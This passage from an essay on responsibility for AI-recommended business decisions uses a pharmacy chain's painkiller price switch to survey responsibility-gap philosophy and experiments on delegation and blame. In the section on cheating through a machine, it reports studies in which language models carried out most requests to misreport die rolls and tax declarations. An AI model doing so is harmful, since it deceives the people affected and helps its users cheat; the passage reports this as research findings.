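Some of the measures, such as writing down a forecast first or fixing a stopping rule, cost almost nothing for a business of any size. The vendor can more easily pay for the back-test by income group because it can spread the cost over all its clients, and small firms could refuse to buy without one. The owner also has an advantage over the large chain. If each of her 60 poor customers comes in once a month for the painkiller, she can ask nearly all of them about the change within a few weeks instead of simulating them.

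## Who is morally responsible when a manager follows the recommendation?

Suppose the category manager approves the painkiller switch, and one of the 220 poor customers who stop buying spends a month with untreated back pain. If the manager, the director and the vendor all have good excuses, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning that no one is to blame for the harm.

### Control and knowledge

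Philosophers usually hold that someone is blameworthy for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. A cashier who hands over the day's takings to a robber at gunpoint lacks control, and one who overcharges customers because the till has the wrong price lacks knowledge.

Neither excuse works if she caused the situation herself. If the cashier had switched off the till's price updates because they annoyed her, that decision would make her blameworthy.

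It is harder to say how much a manager must have known to be blamed for following a bad forecast. If knowing that forecasts are sometimes wrong is enough, everyone who uses a forecast is to blame for every error in it. If the manager must have known that this forecast would fail for these customers, hardly anyone is ever to blame. Much of the dispute about AI and responsibility is about where to set the requirement between these two extremes.

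The category manager had control over the approval because she could have refused to sign. She approved the switch despite a forecast that 60 poor customers would stop buying, so she can't plead ignorance about a loss of that size. Ignorance could excuse her for at most the loss of the other 160.

### Matthias's argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer tells the buyer how the machine will behave, and the buyer accepts responsibility for using it as described. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

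Matthias thinks this arrangement breaks down with machines that learn. One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since the sale. The argument runs roughly as follows:

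1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

The second step is the most doubtful, because people may not need to predict the particular case to be responsible for it. Matthias considers a manufacturer who knows that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He argues that this doesn't help settle who is responsible, because it doesn't rule out errors. But people do blame others for risks known only as statistics. A company that sells heaters knowing that one in a thousand catches fire can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know which one. For Matthias's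 critics, the main point is that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning. Matthias accepts this, but calls it "a different point".

He also considers having a person make the final choice. In a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer, he says the "trivial solution" would be for a human expert to verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He rejects this because the developers built the system for places that have no expert, and he says nobody would need the machine if there were always an expert to control it. Companies that use simulated customers have adopted an arrangement similar to the one he rejected, but their managers are often not experts in the system they supervise.

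Matthias adds that nobody can supervise a machine that has more information than its operator or works too fast. Speed isn't the problem in the pharmacy, where the manager has one file and an afternoon. The simulation does appear to have more information than she does. But the chain could have found the error by trying the $4 painkiller in a few shops first. So the argument shows at most that the manager couldn't have known about the error that afternoon.

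It also doesn't matter much whether the system learns while in use. The chain's simulation could stay the same for a year and be wrong about poor customers throughout. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that responsibility gaps can also come from complicated organisations and from software that its users can't understand.

The strongest case for a responsibility gap is therefore one in which people test the system sensibly and it still fails. Suppose a simulation is badly wrong about poor customers for one product in ten. It has a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of passing three separate back-tests. A company could easily buy such a system, rely on it for the painkiller, and hurt people without anyone having been careless.

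### Does the blame lead back to whoever adopted the tool?

The philosopher Peter Königs thinks responsibility gaps are rarer than Matthias supposed. His critic Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), quotes him as saying that a manufacturer, programmer or operator who was negligent, reckless or malicious is clearly blameworthy. Königs finds it implausible that the machine's autonomy would excuse them. On this view, a director who bought the simulation without having it tested on poor customers is to blame for the unexpected 160, even if he never heard of the painkiller. He couldn't have predicted this error, but he should have known that an untested forecast may go wrong for somebody. Königs accepts that a gap can remain when everybody was careful, but he thinks we needn't worry too much about it.

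Champagne has two objections. The first is that telling engineers to foresee and limit the harm is useless if the machine really decides for itself. The second is that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is bad by definition, so nobody can consistently accept that one exists and not mind it.

The first objection applies only to machines with something like free will. Champagne says that if the manufacturer had some input in a robot's deed, the robot was not truly autonomous. A program that forecasts painkiller sales is far from autonomous in this sense. The second objection is largely about the definition of "gap". Königs has said that if a gap is by definition a problem, he would deny that gaps exist. He could do so without changing his mind about whether the director or the manager deserves blame.

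Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as two possibilities. If responsibility leads back to a human, there is no gap. If it doesn't, and the machine isn't a fit target for blame, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit, so again there is no gap. The second case is like a barn fire started by lightning, where nobody looks for a culprit.

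But unlike a lightning strike, the customer's back pain happened because a company took a risk to get a higher margin. Tigard may be right that no culprit is missing, but she can reasonably ask why the chain took that risk and whether it will bring back the $2 packet, and she still has no answer.

Johannes Himmelreich disputes the claim that nobody has control. He argues that a commander can control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. The director likewise decides whether anyone uses the simulation for basic medicines, and can stop its use. This answers only half of Matthias's argument, because responsibility also requires that the director had some reason to expect harm. A duty to test the system before using it would meet this second requirement.

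It therefore matters who decides how much testing is enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Simpson and Müller, who note that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if engineers took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept AI failures on similar terms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that engineers shouldn't settle it alone. They point to medicine, where courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions about whether a doctor was negligent, partly because those opinions can reflect the profession's interests.

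The same could happen with simulated customers. If vendors set the standard, they might decide that a back-test of average sales is enough. The painkiller forecast would have passed that test, since the total loss was exactly 300 buyers. The chain could then say that everyone had taken reasonable care. The sceptics are right that carelessness explains many apparent gaps, but they need a standard of care that companies can't write for themselves.

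### Many hands

At least five people had a part in the painkiller decision. An engineer built the simulation, a purchasing officer chose it, an analyst ran it, the category manager signed the decision, and the director had asked for the margin. The engineer assumed that the chain would test the simulation for errors about poor customers, and the analyst assumed that the vendor had done so. Each person's fault may be too small to deserve much blame, even though together they contributed to a serious harm. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*.

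A small fault can still matter. Suppose each of the five has a 30% chance of noticing the error if she checks as carefully as she would alone. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%. If each of them relaxes because the others are checking, and has only a 10% chance of noticing it, the chance that all of them miss it rises to 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%.

Each might say that her own carelessness made no difference. But if just one of them had stayed careful, the chance of missing the error would have been about 46%, so her carelessness added 13 percentage points to the risk, which isn't negligible. However, outsiders may never find out who was careless.

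In other cases, each person's share of responsibility is tiny. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the example of pollution, where it probably wouldn't make sense to make each individual pay for her contribution, though other people might still blame her. A clerk who entered one of the 10,000 customer profiles may have such a small share, but the director doesn't.

### Can the company itself be to blame?

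In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French argued that a company can be a moral agent. Its positions, rules and policies form an internal decision structure, which turns what individuals do into a decision the company makes for its own reasons. A company can therefore have a policy of raising margins even if nobody who works there personally cares about margins.

Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown that a group's decision can differ from what most of its members want. Suppose three board members are deciding about the painkiller, and each would switch only if the forecast is reliable and the expected loss of customers is acceptable.

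| | Is the forecast reliable? | Is the loss acceptable? | Should the chain switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the first two questions and acts on the answers, the chain switches, even though two of the three members think it shouldn't. Each of those two can truthfully say she was against switching. List and Pettit conclude that a group can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

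A common reply is that blaming a company is pointless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, borrowing a phrase, describe such entities as having "no soul to blame and no body to kick". If the chain pays a fine, the money comes from its shareholders, and perhaps indirectly from staff who never saw the file. The people who made the decision can avoid blame by letting it fall on the company.

This is a good reason not to blame only the company. List and Pettit don't think that a group's responsibility replaces that of its members, and the two board members who opposed the switch could have asked for a vote on the third question. But there is some point in holding the company responsible, because it can do things for the customer that the category manager can't do alone, such as restocking the $2 packet, paying compensation and changing its procedures.

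Danaher reports that List has since suggested that some AI systems might bear a form of responsibility, much as groups do. The pharmacy's simulation is a poor candidate because it can't consider the customer's complaint, regret what happened or make amends.

### What does the vendor owe?

Kirsten Martin, a business ethicist, rejects the defence that a vendor sold a forecast and its client made the decision. She argues that algorithms are not neutral, because their designers make choices that favour some people's interests over others'. The designers also decide how large a role the user has in the decision. If they leave the user unable to take responsibility for it, Martin says, the firm that designed the algorithm is accountable for the consequences.

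Suppose the vendor can adjust its simulation in two ways. The first, which it used for the painkiller, has an error of 8 percentage points for poor customers and 2 for everyone else. The second has an error of 4 points for everybody. Since one buyer in five is poor, the first has an average error of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 points, compared with 4 for the second. An engineer who wants the lowest average error will choose the first. This is a moral choice, though he may not notice, because the second would halve the error for poor customers.

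The lung cancer system in Matthias's footnote involved a similar choice. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant that it told more healthy people they were ill. Matthias thinks that the programmer did the best he could and can't justly be held responsible for the false alarms, as long as everyone knows the system's limits beforehand. On Martin's view, the programmer's firm should still have to defend the choice. The two views are compatible if the firm can give good reasons for the choice, because it can be required to defend a choice without deserving blame for it.

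The vendor's best reply is that it can't know what every client will do with a forecast. That would be a good defence for a firm that sells spreadsheets, but it is weaker for one that advertises its simulation as a guide to prices, and weaker still if the firm keeps secret how accurate the simulation is for poor customers. Clients can also obscure their own responsibility by handing a decision to someone or something else, which Rubel and colleagues, whose work Danaher discusses, call *agency laundering*. If the director chose this vendor because its forecasts usually favour higher prices, he can't blame the vendor for the result.

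### Taking responsibility willingly

Some philosophers think people can close a responsibility gap by choosing to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens argue that a person can accept blame in advance for what an autonomous machine does, and Kiener argues that a person can also do so afterwards. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose something similar for medical AI whose workings doctors can't inspect. They think the people involved should voluntarily take some responsibility for things they aren't, strictly speaking, blameworthy for.

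Before the switch, the pharmacy director could announce that if more than 100 poor customers leave, he will restock the $2 packet and explain himself to them. That would give him a good reason to order a trial first.

But a promise can't make the director guilty of something that wasn't his fault. If a mother says "blame me" when her adult son crashes a car, she may pay for the damage, but she didn't drive badly. The director can take on a duty to answer for what happened and to put things right. The promise must also be voluntary. A company could protect itself, without helping its customers, by writing into a junior manager's contract that she accepts full responsibility for every forecast. She might sign because she needs the job.

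Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people often have to answer for what happened, whether or not they volunteer to. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck, despite driving with perfect care. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to call the death bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks he owes the parents an account of what happened, even if he can only tell them that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

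Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Since many people help to build, test and use an AI system, he concludes that there is an abundance of responsible people instead of a gap, and that the challenge is how to deal with so many. Other philosophers would reject his starting point. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable for what reflects their judgement, so he doesn't count the driver as answerable.

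Kiener's account of the driver is persuasive, but it applies less clearly to a shop. Every driver has an obligation to avoid hitting pedestrians, whereas a shop doesn't normally have to keep selling a product at a price people can afford. That obligation is more plausible for the only pharmacy in a town than for one across the road from a supermarket. An abundance of responsibility also has a practical drawback. If the manager, the director, the analyst and the vendor must all answer for the decision, the customer may receive an apology from each of them and still not get the painkiller.

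### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher defends the opposite view for a limited class of decisions. Some choices are tragic because a person has two serious moral obligations and can't fulfil both. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator, and they failed someone whatever they decided. Danaher thinks it is often unfair to blame people for such choices and cruel to make them carry the guilt. If a reliable machine made the choice, it would feel no distress, and society could accept that nobody was responsible for the outcome.

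His conditions are that the choice really is tragic, that the machine is reliable and weighs the competing obligations, and that people discuss openly beforehand whether to delegate. If the machine does serious and unexpected harm, a public insurance fund could compensate the victims without anyone having to be liable.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that nobody sheds responsibility by delegating. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice that follows would leave a moral stain on whoever made it. People accept this when two parties take a dispute to an arbitrator, because the purpose of using an arbitrator is to keep the decision separate from the parties.

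Even if Danaher is right, his argument doesn't apply to the painkiller switch. The chain has no moral obligation to triple its margin, so its conflict between profit and customers isn't a conflict between two obligations. It could also keep the $2 packet in its poorest districts and still make more money than before. His argument would fit better if a factory fire left the chain with 1,000 packets for 3,000 people in pain. The manager might then be glad of a system that shared out the packets by need, and it would be harsh to blame her for the 2,000 people who got none.

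### Four kinds of gap

These philosophers disagree less than they seem to, because they often use "responsibility" to mean different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of gap. A *culpability gap* arises when nobody deserves blame for a harm. A *moral accountability gap* arises when the people involved can't explain why they acted as they did, as when a doctor doesn't understand the program behind her diagnosis. A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. An *active responsibility gap* arises when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or aren't able or motivated to fulfil it.

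Matthias and Königs mainly argue about culpability. Kiener writes about accountability, so he can find abundant responsibility in a case where Matthias finds none, and both can be right. A director who promises to answer for the forecast closes an accountability gap but does not close any culpability gap. Danaher's proposal is partly about active responsibility, since he wants to free some people from the duty to make tragic choices.

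The distinctions also apply to the painkiller case. If the chain failed to test the forecast on poor customers, there is probably no culpability gap. There is an accountability gap, because the manager can't tell a customer why the system forecast 3%. Public accountability hardly arises for a private shop, though it would if the chain ran pharmacies for a public health service. The active responsibility gap came first, because before anyone ran the simulation, nobody at the chain thought it was their job to ask what would happen to poor customers. The chain can close that gap by giving somebody the job, even if philosophers still disagree about blame.

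Some disagreement remains. *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology. One question it considers unsettled is how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. A case with no culprit looks like a responsibility gap if a customer's anger is itself evidence that someone wronged her, but it looks like bad luck if anger is appropriate only once someone has done wrong.

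### Three versions of the painkiller decision

**The manager ignores a warning.** The vendor warns on the first page of the file that it hasn't tested the forecast on people with low incomes. The manager reads the warning and signs anyway because she wants to go home.

All these philosophers could agree that she is to blame. She had control, she knew of the risk, and she could have learned more with a phone call. If the forecast had happened to be right, she would have been just as careless, though responsible for less harm.

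They would disagree more about the others. Under the traditional rule in Matthias's candle example, the vendor's warning passes responsibility to the chain. Martin could reply that a vendor selling forecasts for pricing medicines should have tested them on poor people instead of just mentioning that it hadn't. Königs would also blame the director if he was negligent in buying an untested simulation. French, List and Pettit would say the company shares the blame if its procedures allow a manager to approve a file with an unresolved warning. The problem of many hands is small here because one person's fault stands out. Kiener would have each of them answer for a harm that they helped to cause and had a duty to guard against. The director could also offer to take responsibility, but that shouldn't erase the manager's. Danaher's argument doesn't excuse the manager, since her choice wasn't tragic.

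**The manager checks carefully, but the forecast is wrong.** She asks for back-tests on three earlier price rises in poor districts, and the simulation passes all of them. She phones two pharmacists, who expect no trouble. The vendor has disclosed everything it knows, and the director gave her a week to check.

This is the version that divides the positions most.

| | Manager | Director | Company | Vendor |
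|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Königs and Tigard | Not to blame | Not to blame, as he had it tested | Not to blame | Not to blame unless careless |
| Many hands | At most a tiny share | At most a tiny share | May have caused harm that no member is to blame for | At most a tiny share |
| French; List and Pettit | Not to blame | Not to blame | To blame only if better procedures were reasonable | Judged as a company in the same way |
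| Martin | Less accountable if the design left her little role | Accountable for how he uses the tool | Accountable for how it uses the tool | Accountable for its design choices |
| Kiener | Must answer if she had a duty to guard against the harm | The same | The same, if companies can be answerable | The same |
| Champagne and Tonkens | May accept blame freely | Well placed to accept it | Could promise remedies | Could promise remedies |

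Matthias would call this a responsibility gap, Königs would say it needn't worry us much, and Tigard would deny that it is a gap. Danaher wouldn't welcome it as a benefit of delegation, because the choice still wasn't tragic. None of them has to blame the manager for the 160 customers she didn't expect to lose, and doing so would be unjust. But her excuse doesn't cover the 60 she did expect to lose. She, the director and the company chose to accept that loss for the sake of the margin, and they owe those customers a reason whether or not the forecast was accurate.

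If the vendor had hidden a fourth back-test that the simulation failed, the vendor would clearly be to blame for misleading a careful client.

**The manager has no time, and the company punishes overrides.** The director sends her 40 recommendations at four o'clock and wants them back by five, which leaves 90 seconds for each. Two colleagues who overrode the system last year lost their bonuses. She signs all 40. When a newspaper reports on the painkiller, the company says that a manager reviewed and approved the change.

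The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for situations like this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Danaher notes that Elish applied the idea to automated driving, where the users who take the blame typically have no say in how the system works.

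Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an Uber car that was driving itself, with a human operator on board, when its sensing system failed and it ran over a pedestrian. They argue that the legal process relied on a narrow notion of control, which focused attention on the operator and away from others who had shaped the system.

A company can create a crumple zone for good reasons. *Don't blame me* reports an experiment in which people who supervised a drone made better decisions only when the software left them a single option. A company might sensibly restrict its supervisors this way, but then it shouldn't hold them responsible as if they had been free to choose. The paper warns that heavily restricted supervisors can end up as scapegoats.

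The manager in this version lacks knowledge, and her control is limited because she is penalised for overriding recommendations. Matthias's argument would excuse her, but there would be no responsibility gap, because the director could easily foresee that nobody can check a forecast in 90 seconds. On Königs's view, the blame traces back to the director. The company is also to blame, and French's idea is most useful in this version because the penalty is company policy and would remain if the director left. Colleagues who knew about the penalty and kept quiet have a small share of the blame. Martin would also blame the vendor if it had designed the software for approvals at this speed, for instance with a button that accepts all 40 at once. The manager can't freely accept responsibility under these conditions, so a contract stating that she accepts it means little. If the director says he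 left the decision to the system, he is laundering his agency, and Danaher's defence of tragic choices doesn't help him.

She is still partly responsible. The prospect of losing a bonus is unpleasant, but it didn't force her to sign, and by signing she told others that she had reviewed files she had barely opened. Kiener would still expect her to answer for her part. She could at least have written "approved without review" on each file, which takes a few seconds and would have left the director to explain why.

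## Does AI advice change how people behave and whom they blame?

The pharmacy chain's director told the system to look for higher margins. He never told it to take a cheap painkiller away from poor customers, and he might have refused to sign such an order. Experiments suggest that many people who won't cheat directly will still give a machine a goal that leads it to cheat for them.

### Cheating through a machine

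Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a task that earlier research had linked to fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for reporting a 1, two for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents in total, but anyone who reported ten sixes got 60 cents.

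In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who or what reported | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter each result | 95% |
| Program following rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
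| Program trained on examples | Choose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people did the same task, and everyone outside the control group could choose whether to delegate. About half of those with the choice delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

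The figure for the dial is hard to compare with the others because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. People who turned it at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the results to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest or having others see them that way. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has explicitly told the program to lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program and tell herself that she never asked for a lie.

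An instruction to maximise margin works much like the dial. The system might meet the goal by finding a cheaper supplier or by charging more to customers who have no other shop nearby, and the director needn't know which. But everyone in the experiment knew that reporting a 1 as a 6 was a lie, while the director may honestly not have thought about poor customers. Either way, the chain could show him some of the changes the system would make to reach his goal and ask him to approve those, not just the goal.

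Many managers now instruct language models by typing sentences. When 390 participants did this, about a quarter asked for some cheating, about the same share as with rules. They weren't clearly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. In a second task, people declared earnings and paid tax on them, which went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. So vague ways of giving instructions seem to encourage cheating much more than giving them to a machine does.

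However, the language models were far more likely than people to cheat when asked. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60% of such requests in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so current ones may behave differently. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, was the most effective safeguard, and general reminders about honesty worked less well. By analogy, the chain should probably forbid its system to recommend dropping basic medicines, rather than rely on telling it to treat customers fairly. If the system replaced an analyst who might have objected, the chain has also lost that safeguard.

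Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Neither that game nor the die-roll task was set in a business.

### Feeling responsible

Software can also change how responsible a supervisor feels by limiting what she can choose. In an experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 people watched ten short videos of a delivery drone. In each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and six possible actions appeared on the screen. Depending on the group, the software let participants choose from all six, or only four, two or one. They had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

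The tenth flight crashed no matter what the participants did. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with one option felt less responsible than those in every other group, while people with two options didn't differ significantly from people with six. The developer's share of responsibility did not depend on the number of options. The paper's abstract reports no change in the AI system's share either, but its results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

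Anyone who designs supervision faces a dilemma, because the only restriction that improved people's decisions also made them feel less responsible, and responsibility is one reason for having a supervisor. *Don't blame me* suggests removing bad options while leaving a meaningful choice. People who had such a choice still felt responsible, but their decisions were no better than those of people who had all six options.

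The tenth flight also shows a problem with measuring people's control by their feelings. Participants with two, four or six options felt responsible for a crash they couldn't have prevented. A company could exploit this by giving the category manager two buttons, "approve now" and "approve on Monday". She might feel that the decision was hers even though she could do nothing for the poor customers. The participants were novices watching a simulation, so an experienced manager might more easily notice that both buttons mean approval.

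### Whom do observers blame?

People could shift blame by delegating long before AI. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how well this works between people. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for the first two players and one each for the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second player. One of the two players who stood to lose could then give up a point to take as many as seven from the others.

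First players who made the unfair choice themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second player made that choice, they lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. Only 17% of first players delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56% did when someone could, and delegating then earned them more on average than making either choice themselves. When they delegated to a computerised die and it produced the unfair division, they lost 2.98 points, so delegating to a die shifted less blame than delegating to a person.

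Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that offered interim managers to make unpopular decisions, so that new permanent leaders could arrive "untainted by any residual negative feelings" towards their predecessors.

People can be blamed for a bad outcome even when they had no good option. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) reports an experiment in which players who could choose only between two unfair outcomes still took some of the blame off the person who had limited them to those options. Customers could similarly shift some blame to a category manager who can choose only between two harmful price rises.

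*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people can shift blame to a machine. In the experiment, 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each participant decided whether another person's pay would depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm for others, and the researchers gave the algorithm the same error rate as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could then reward or fine the participant up to €4.

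After a failure, participants who had delegated to a machine received €1.30 on average, compared with €0.85 for those who had done the work themselves. Delegating to a person gained them about 10 cents, which was not statistically significant. Judging from the published averages and significance tests, the gain was about 35 cents larger with a machine than with a person, with a margin of error of more than 50 cents, so the difference could be chance. Feier and colleagues nevertheless conclude that machines make better scapegoats than people. Participants didn't take advantage of any such difference, since they weren't significantly more likely to delegate to a machine than to a person.

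The two experiments on delegation may also differ because the second player in Zurich chose to enrich himself at others' expense, while the delegate in Germany made an honest mistake. The painkiller decision involves both kinds of harm. The chain accepted the loss of 60 poor customers for profit, and it lost another 160 because the forecast was wrong.

The category manager has taken advice but still makes the decision herself, at least officially. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied this situation with real money in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some first read advice written by GPT-4 or by a person. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point they spent took three points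 from the decision-maker.

| Advice received | Points spent punishing a selfish choice |
|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.34 |
| None | 5.41 |
| To be generous | 6.12 |

Observers punished selfish decision-makers about a fifth less if they had followed selfish advice, and more if they had rejected generous advice. Whether the advice came from AI or a person made no detectable difference to the punishment, although observers held selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed AI than when they had followed a person.

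### Blame at work

Other researchers have used business settings, although most of their participants only imagined the situation. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. The studies described a bank employee who processed loans with a teammate. A harmful mistake occurred, such as discrimination against applicants, and it was unclear which of the two had caused it. On a 100-point scale, people rated the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was human, even when they imagined being the employee. They seem to have reasoned that the AI had less freedom to act differently. The researchers hadn't registered these studies in advance, and no real jobs or bonuses were at stake.

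An experiment led by BCG points the other way. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals checked a document containing errors. Some thought it came from a human employee, some from an AI tool, and some from a named AI "employee". The last group found fewer errors, put more of the blame on the AI, and were more likely to ask a colleague to check the work. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* also reports that managers review an AI's work less carefully once they think of it as a coworker instead of software.

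These results may be compatible. If people excuse an AI because it seems to have little freedom, giving it a name and a job title could make it seem freer, and so easier to blame. No experiment described here tested that explanation.

Companies may have another reason to present a decision as AI's. In six experiments with more than 2,500 people, HKUST (2026) found that participants who imagined being interns or employees accepted negative judgments more readily from AI than from human managers. They saw AI as less emotional and therefore more impartial. An employee who accepts a poor rating because AI seems impartial may not ask whether the rating is right.

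In most of these experiments, participants divide blame between a person and an adviser, teammate or machine, so the results show little about how much people blame the company. Lufthansa's experience suggests that a company can't count on escaping blame by pointing to its software. After its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for a sharp rise in fares. Feier and colleagues report that this explanation did little to calm the public, and that the head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

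### When following is easier to defend

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. A supervisor could follow advice she distrusts to protect herself, which would not be automation bias.

Employers can encourage people to follow AI advice. In a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, participants acting as managers set bonuses for decision-makers who had received AI recommendations (Workplace Journal, 2025). According to a press release on ResponseSource, decision-makers who went against the recommendation often received smaller bonuses, even when their own judgement had led to a better result.

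Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose the category manager would lose $1,000 of her bonus for following a recommendation that turned out to be wrong, but $4,000 for overriding one that was right. If she thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability *p*, following it costs her $1,000 × *p* on average, and overriding it costs her $4,000 × (1 − *p*). Overriding is cheaper for her only if

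*p* > 4,000 / (4,000 + 1,000) = 80%.

She would therefore sign a recommendation she thought was 75% likely to be wrong. If the penalties were equal, she would override it once she thought it more likely wrong than right. In McLaughlin and Spiess's (2022) formal model of the same problem, decision-makers respond too strongly to recommendations if they personally stand to lose by departing from them.

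Even without a formal policy, the pharmacy manager may be penalized more for blocking the switch than for approving it. If she blocks it, the file will contain a forecast of $7,640 a month in extra profit, which the director can hold against her. If she approves it and 220 poor customers stop buying, the sales total will match the forecast, and perhaps nobody will ask about those customers.

The Americans in the experiment by Leib and colleagues spent about 2.2 points punishing people who ignored selfish advice and gave to the charity, roughly half of what they spent on people who followed the advice. The public might therefore think better of the manager for overriding the system, but the director, who wants the margin, decides her bonus.

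The evidence that people use algorithms to protect themselves from blame is mixed. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, found that 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany were more inclined to leave dismissals to an algorithm than promotions, which fits a wish to avoid blame. But Leib and colleagues cite research by Aschauer and others in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes managers who use an algorithm's performance ratings when they like the result and disregard them when they don't, often to avoid giving an employee a poor rating.

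People may also follow recommendations because changing them is too much work. The University of Salzburg paper *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* summarises a study of real hotel prices, in which managers had difficulty adjusting prices because the algorithm made so many recommendations. The hotels would need fewer recommendations or more staff, and rewarding sensible overrides wouldn't help much.

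A list of approvals doesn't show whether managers agreed with the system, were afraid to disagree or had no time to consider its advice. The pharmacy chain could learn more by having its managers send their own forecasts to someone outside their line of management before they open the system's file. If the category manager repeatedly predicts that the chain will lose many poor customers, then approves forecasts that it will lose few, that person should ask her privately why.

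## Who answers in law for a decision recommended by AI?

A customer who loses access to her cheap painkiller may have a good moral complaint but still lose in court. To win compensation, she usually has to show that somebody broke a legal duty owed to her and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law covers. Shareholders and the pharmacy chain also need legal grounds for their own claims. Nobody can sue the simulation, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing.

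### What must a board know before it decides?

Company law places its main duties on board members. The pharmacy's director may not be one, since many senior managers are called directors without sitting on the board.

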